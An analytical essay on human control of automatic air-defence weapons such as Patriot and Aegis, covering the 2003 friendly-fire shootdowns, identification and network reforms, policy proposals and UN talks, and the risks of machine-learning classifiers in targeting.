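The Defense Science Board had recommended training with complex scenarios that included events the crews had not been briefed on. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had adopted part of this advice. It had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had added oversight to the decisions leading to a shot. Trainees worked through incidents like those of 2003 and learned to query the system to check a classification. Hawley does not report whether the fire coordination centre ever took over the final decision.

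The Army still had not substantially lengthened the training, and most of the changes were additions to old courses. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert at managing an air battle. Incidents like those of 2003 kept occurring in tests of later software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

This is the most useful later evidence on the reforms, but like the account of 2006, it gives no rates, so the mistakes could have become much rarer while still occurring. The pattern does fit Hawley's explanation that crews had learned the particular incidents of 2003 better than they had learned to notice computer errors in general. A crew taught to check for an aircraft labelled as an anti-radiation missile may not think to question a drone labelled as an aircraft.

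### Mode 5 and a shared command network

Two technical reforms addressed the other weaknesses the Defense Science Board had found, in IFF and shared awareness. The more advanced form of Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, is called Level 2 and lets an aircraft report its position as well as its identity. If a battery's computer shows a missile where a friendly jet has reported its position, the crew has a specific reason to doubt the symbol.

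A transponder without power cannot reply in any format, and loss of power is the most likely explanation for the Tornado's silence. If 1% of the 41,000 coalition sorties in 2003 had flown without a working transponder, Patriot crews would have faced up to 410 silent friendly flights. Equipment ten times as reliable would have cut that maximum to 41, but those flights would still have needed some other safeguard. The equipment that sends the query can also fail, as it did on USS Gettysburg in 2024.

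The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) is meant to end the isolation of individual batteries by connecting different kinds of radar and launcher to one network. A crew can see tracks from sensors other than its own and fire a launcher that its own radar is not guiding. New command centres on the network replace Patriot's separate battery and battalion shelters. Hawley mentioned IBCS in 2007 as a planned successor to Patriot's command arrangements. The project ran years late after a 2016 user test exposed unstable software, and the Army approved full-rate production in 2023.

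IBCS could have helped on the night White died, when two batteries and their battalion all relied on Patriot tracks. A different type of radar might have shown an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second where Patriot showed a missile, or shown nothing where interference had created a false track. IBCS would have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado only if the network equipment had reached their battery, which was still waiting for its data link.

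A network also brings risks. To combine data from several radars, the software must match reports that describe the same object, and if it matches them wrongly, every crew on the network sees the mistake. The faults in the 2006 test included wrongly matched tracks and lost connections. A single merged track could also hide a disagreement between radars, so crews would benefit more from a display that shows which sensors support a classification and which contradict it.

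### Whether supervision counts as human control

Diplomats and campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the role people should keep in decisions to use force. They disagree about whether a person supervising an automatic air defence system has such control.

Hawley has seen a similar requirement have little effect. American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", but he writes that nobody has clearly defined the term. Developers and users considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley thinks it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automatic weapon reliably. The academic study of 28 air defence systems cited in the first section argues that decades of automation have gradually lowered the standard of control that governments accept.

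Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, defends the American approach. He argues that operators can quickly return Patriot and Aegis to human control, especially when friendly aircraft are nearby, and that the military has used autonomy cautiously. He cites a missile designed to search for mobile launchers, which the Pentagon tested successfully but never fielded because its leaders feared unintended attacks. But changing modes protects an aircraft only if someone recognises the need in time, and his description of Patriot omits the events of 2003, when batteries stayed in automatic mode even though many friendly aircraft were flying.

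In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called for governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the targets, the area and length of use, and the situations in which crews may use them, and said people should be able to supervise the weapons and intervene in time.

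This approach relies less on a veto in the last few seconds. A Phalanx crew has almost no time for a veto, but the gun covers a small area, and a captain can switch it on for only a few minutes. Patriot covers a far larger area and may stay in automatic mode for days. The Red Cross also recommends keeping such weapons away from civilians. Automatic firing near an air route would be hard to reconcile with that recommendation, even under supervision.

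*Hands on the Trigger*, published by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that supervision fails under realistic conditions because time pressure and automation bias lead people to approve the system's decisions without scrutiny. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defences. Most of the weapons described here would therefore be exempt, as they are from the Pentagon's senior review.

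A five-second minimum would probably have changed little. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, by the RAF's estimate, and Patriot's operator override time already allowed a delay of up to 30 seconds in automatic mode. A minimum time gives the operator some chance to object, but the operator also needs a source of information that does not depend on the faulty track. Congress is also considering rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a committee's approval in July, but committee approval does not make the rules law.

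### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In 2019 they agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force, as Work notes, but they have not agreed on how much human control this requires. More than a hundred governments favour a binding treaty. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross jointly urged governments to conclude one by 2026.

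The latest draft is weaker than its supporters had hoped. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a Ukrainian news agency's summary of Washington Post reporting, says the talks had made their greatest progress in years, but that the American and Russian delegations had several provisions removed in the final stage. These were a requirement that a person verify any AI-selected target before a strike, requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably", and a provision on ethics. The convention's members are due to consider the results at a review conference in November 2026.

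If the verification rule had covered air defences, it would have ruled out automatic mode, because nobody verifies each target before Patriot or Auto-Special fires. It is unclear from the summary whether the draft exempted missile defence. The words "predictably" and "reliably" may matter just as much for these weapons. Patriot followed its programmed criteria when it classified the Tornado, but its crew did not know that a friendly jet in a steep descent could meet those criteria.

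### Machine learning in air defence

The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis follow rules that people wrote. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples, and even its designers may be unable to explain a particular decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses that engineers could trace the causes of past accidents because they could read the rules in the older software. The table separates what the military already uses from what it has announced or foreseen.

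| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| Rule-based classification and automatic firing in Patriot and Aegis | In service since the 1980s |
| Machine learning that finds objects in drone footage (Project Maven) | In service, mainly for finding targets on the ground |
| A network of AI agents for battle management and targeting | Announced in June 2026 |
| AI that starts actions while people monitor it | Foreseen in targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 |

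The last two entries come from *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* by Bloomberg, which reviewed the unpublished doctrine. The doctrine contrasts current systems, in which a person starts each action, with future ones that people would only monitor, and suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It covers how American forces choose targets in general, not just in air defence.

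A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Patriot and Aegis can do both in automatic mode, so the statement is true only if "AI" excludes rule-based software. There is no public evidence that a trained model decides when any American air defence weapon fires, though classified upgrades could have gone further than the announced ones.

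The idea of using AI to fix Patriot's mistakes dates back to at least 2007. Hawley wrote that year that its developers were pursuing more artificial intelligence and better ways to recognise aircraft without a transponder, while the combination of computer and crew remained unreliable. Work, who is more hopeful, argues that AI could reduce misidentification in air defence, and that software which combined the data better might have saved Iran Air 655. The second claim is plausible, because Aegis had recorded the airliner's climb and its civilian code. A simple program that compared the spoken reports with those records would have caught the error without machine learning.

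A trained classifier might distinguish aircraft from missiles better than Patriot's broad criteria did, but its accuracy can fall sharply when conditions differ from those in its training data. The earlier example had 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. If a new classifier mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000, as it did in tests, about 71% of its missile alarms are real. If unfamiliar flight patterns raise the error rate to one in 500, only 11% are real, but the alarms would look the same to the crew.

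To be 95% confident that a classifier mislabels fewer than one friendly flight in 10,000, testers would need it to label about 30,000 representative friendly flights without a mistake. Retraining the classifier could change its behaviour and make the old result unreliable. The Department of Defense directive calls for algorithms that engineers can quickly reprogram with new data, and for appropriate tests after each change. In a war, the pressure to update quickly could leave little time for those tests.

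Adding machine learning to Patriot's classification would not necessarily require review by the three senior officials. The directive normally requires a new review when an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms change substantially, but its exemption for supervised defence also covers modified weapons if their intended use stays within the same limits. The ordinary rules on testing, legal review and responsible AI would still apply.

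Projects vary in how carefully they follow those rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, and the coverage does not mention air defence, but monitoring is how a service would discover that a classifier had begun to mislabel friendly aircraft. By February, the Pentagon division that helps to teach these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised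 posts.
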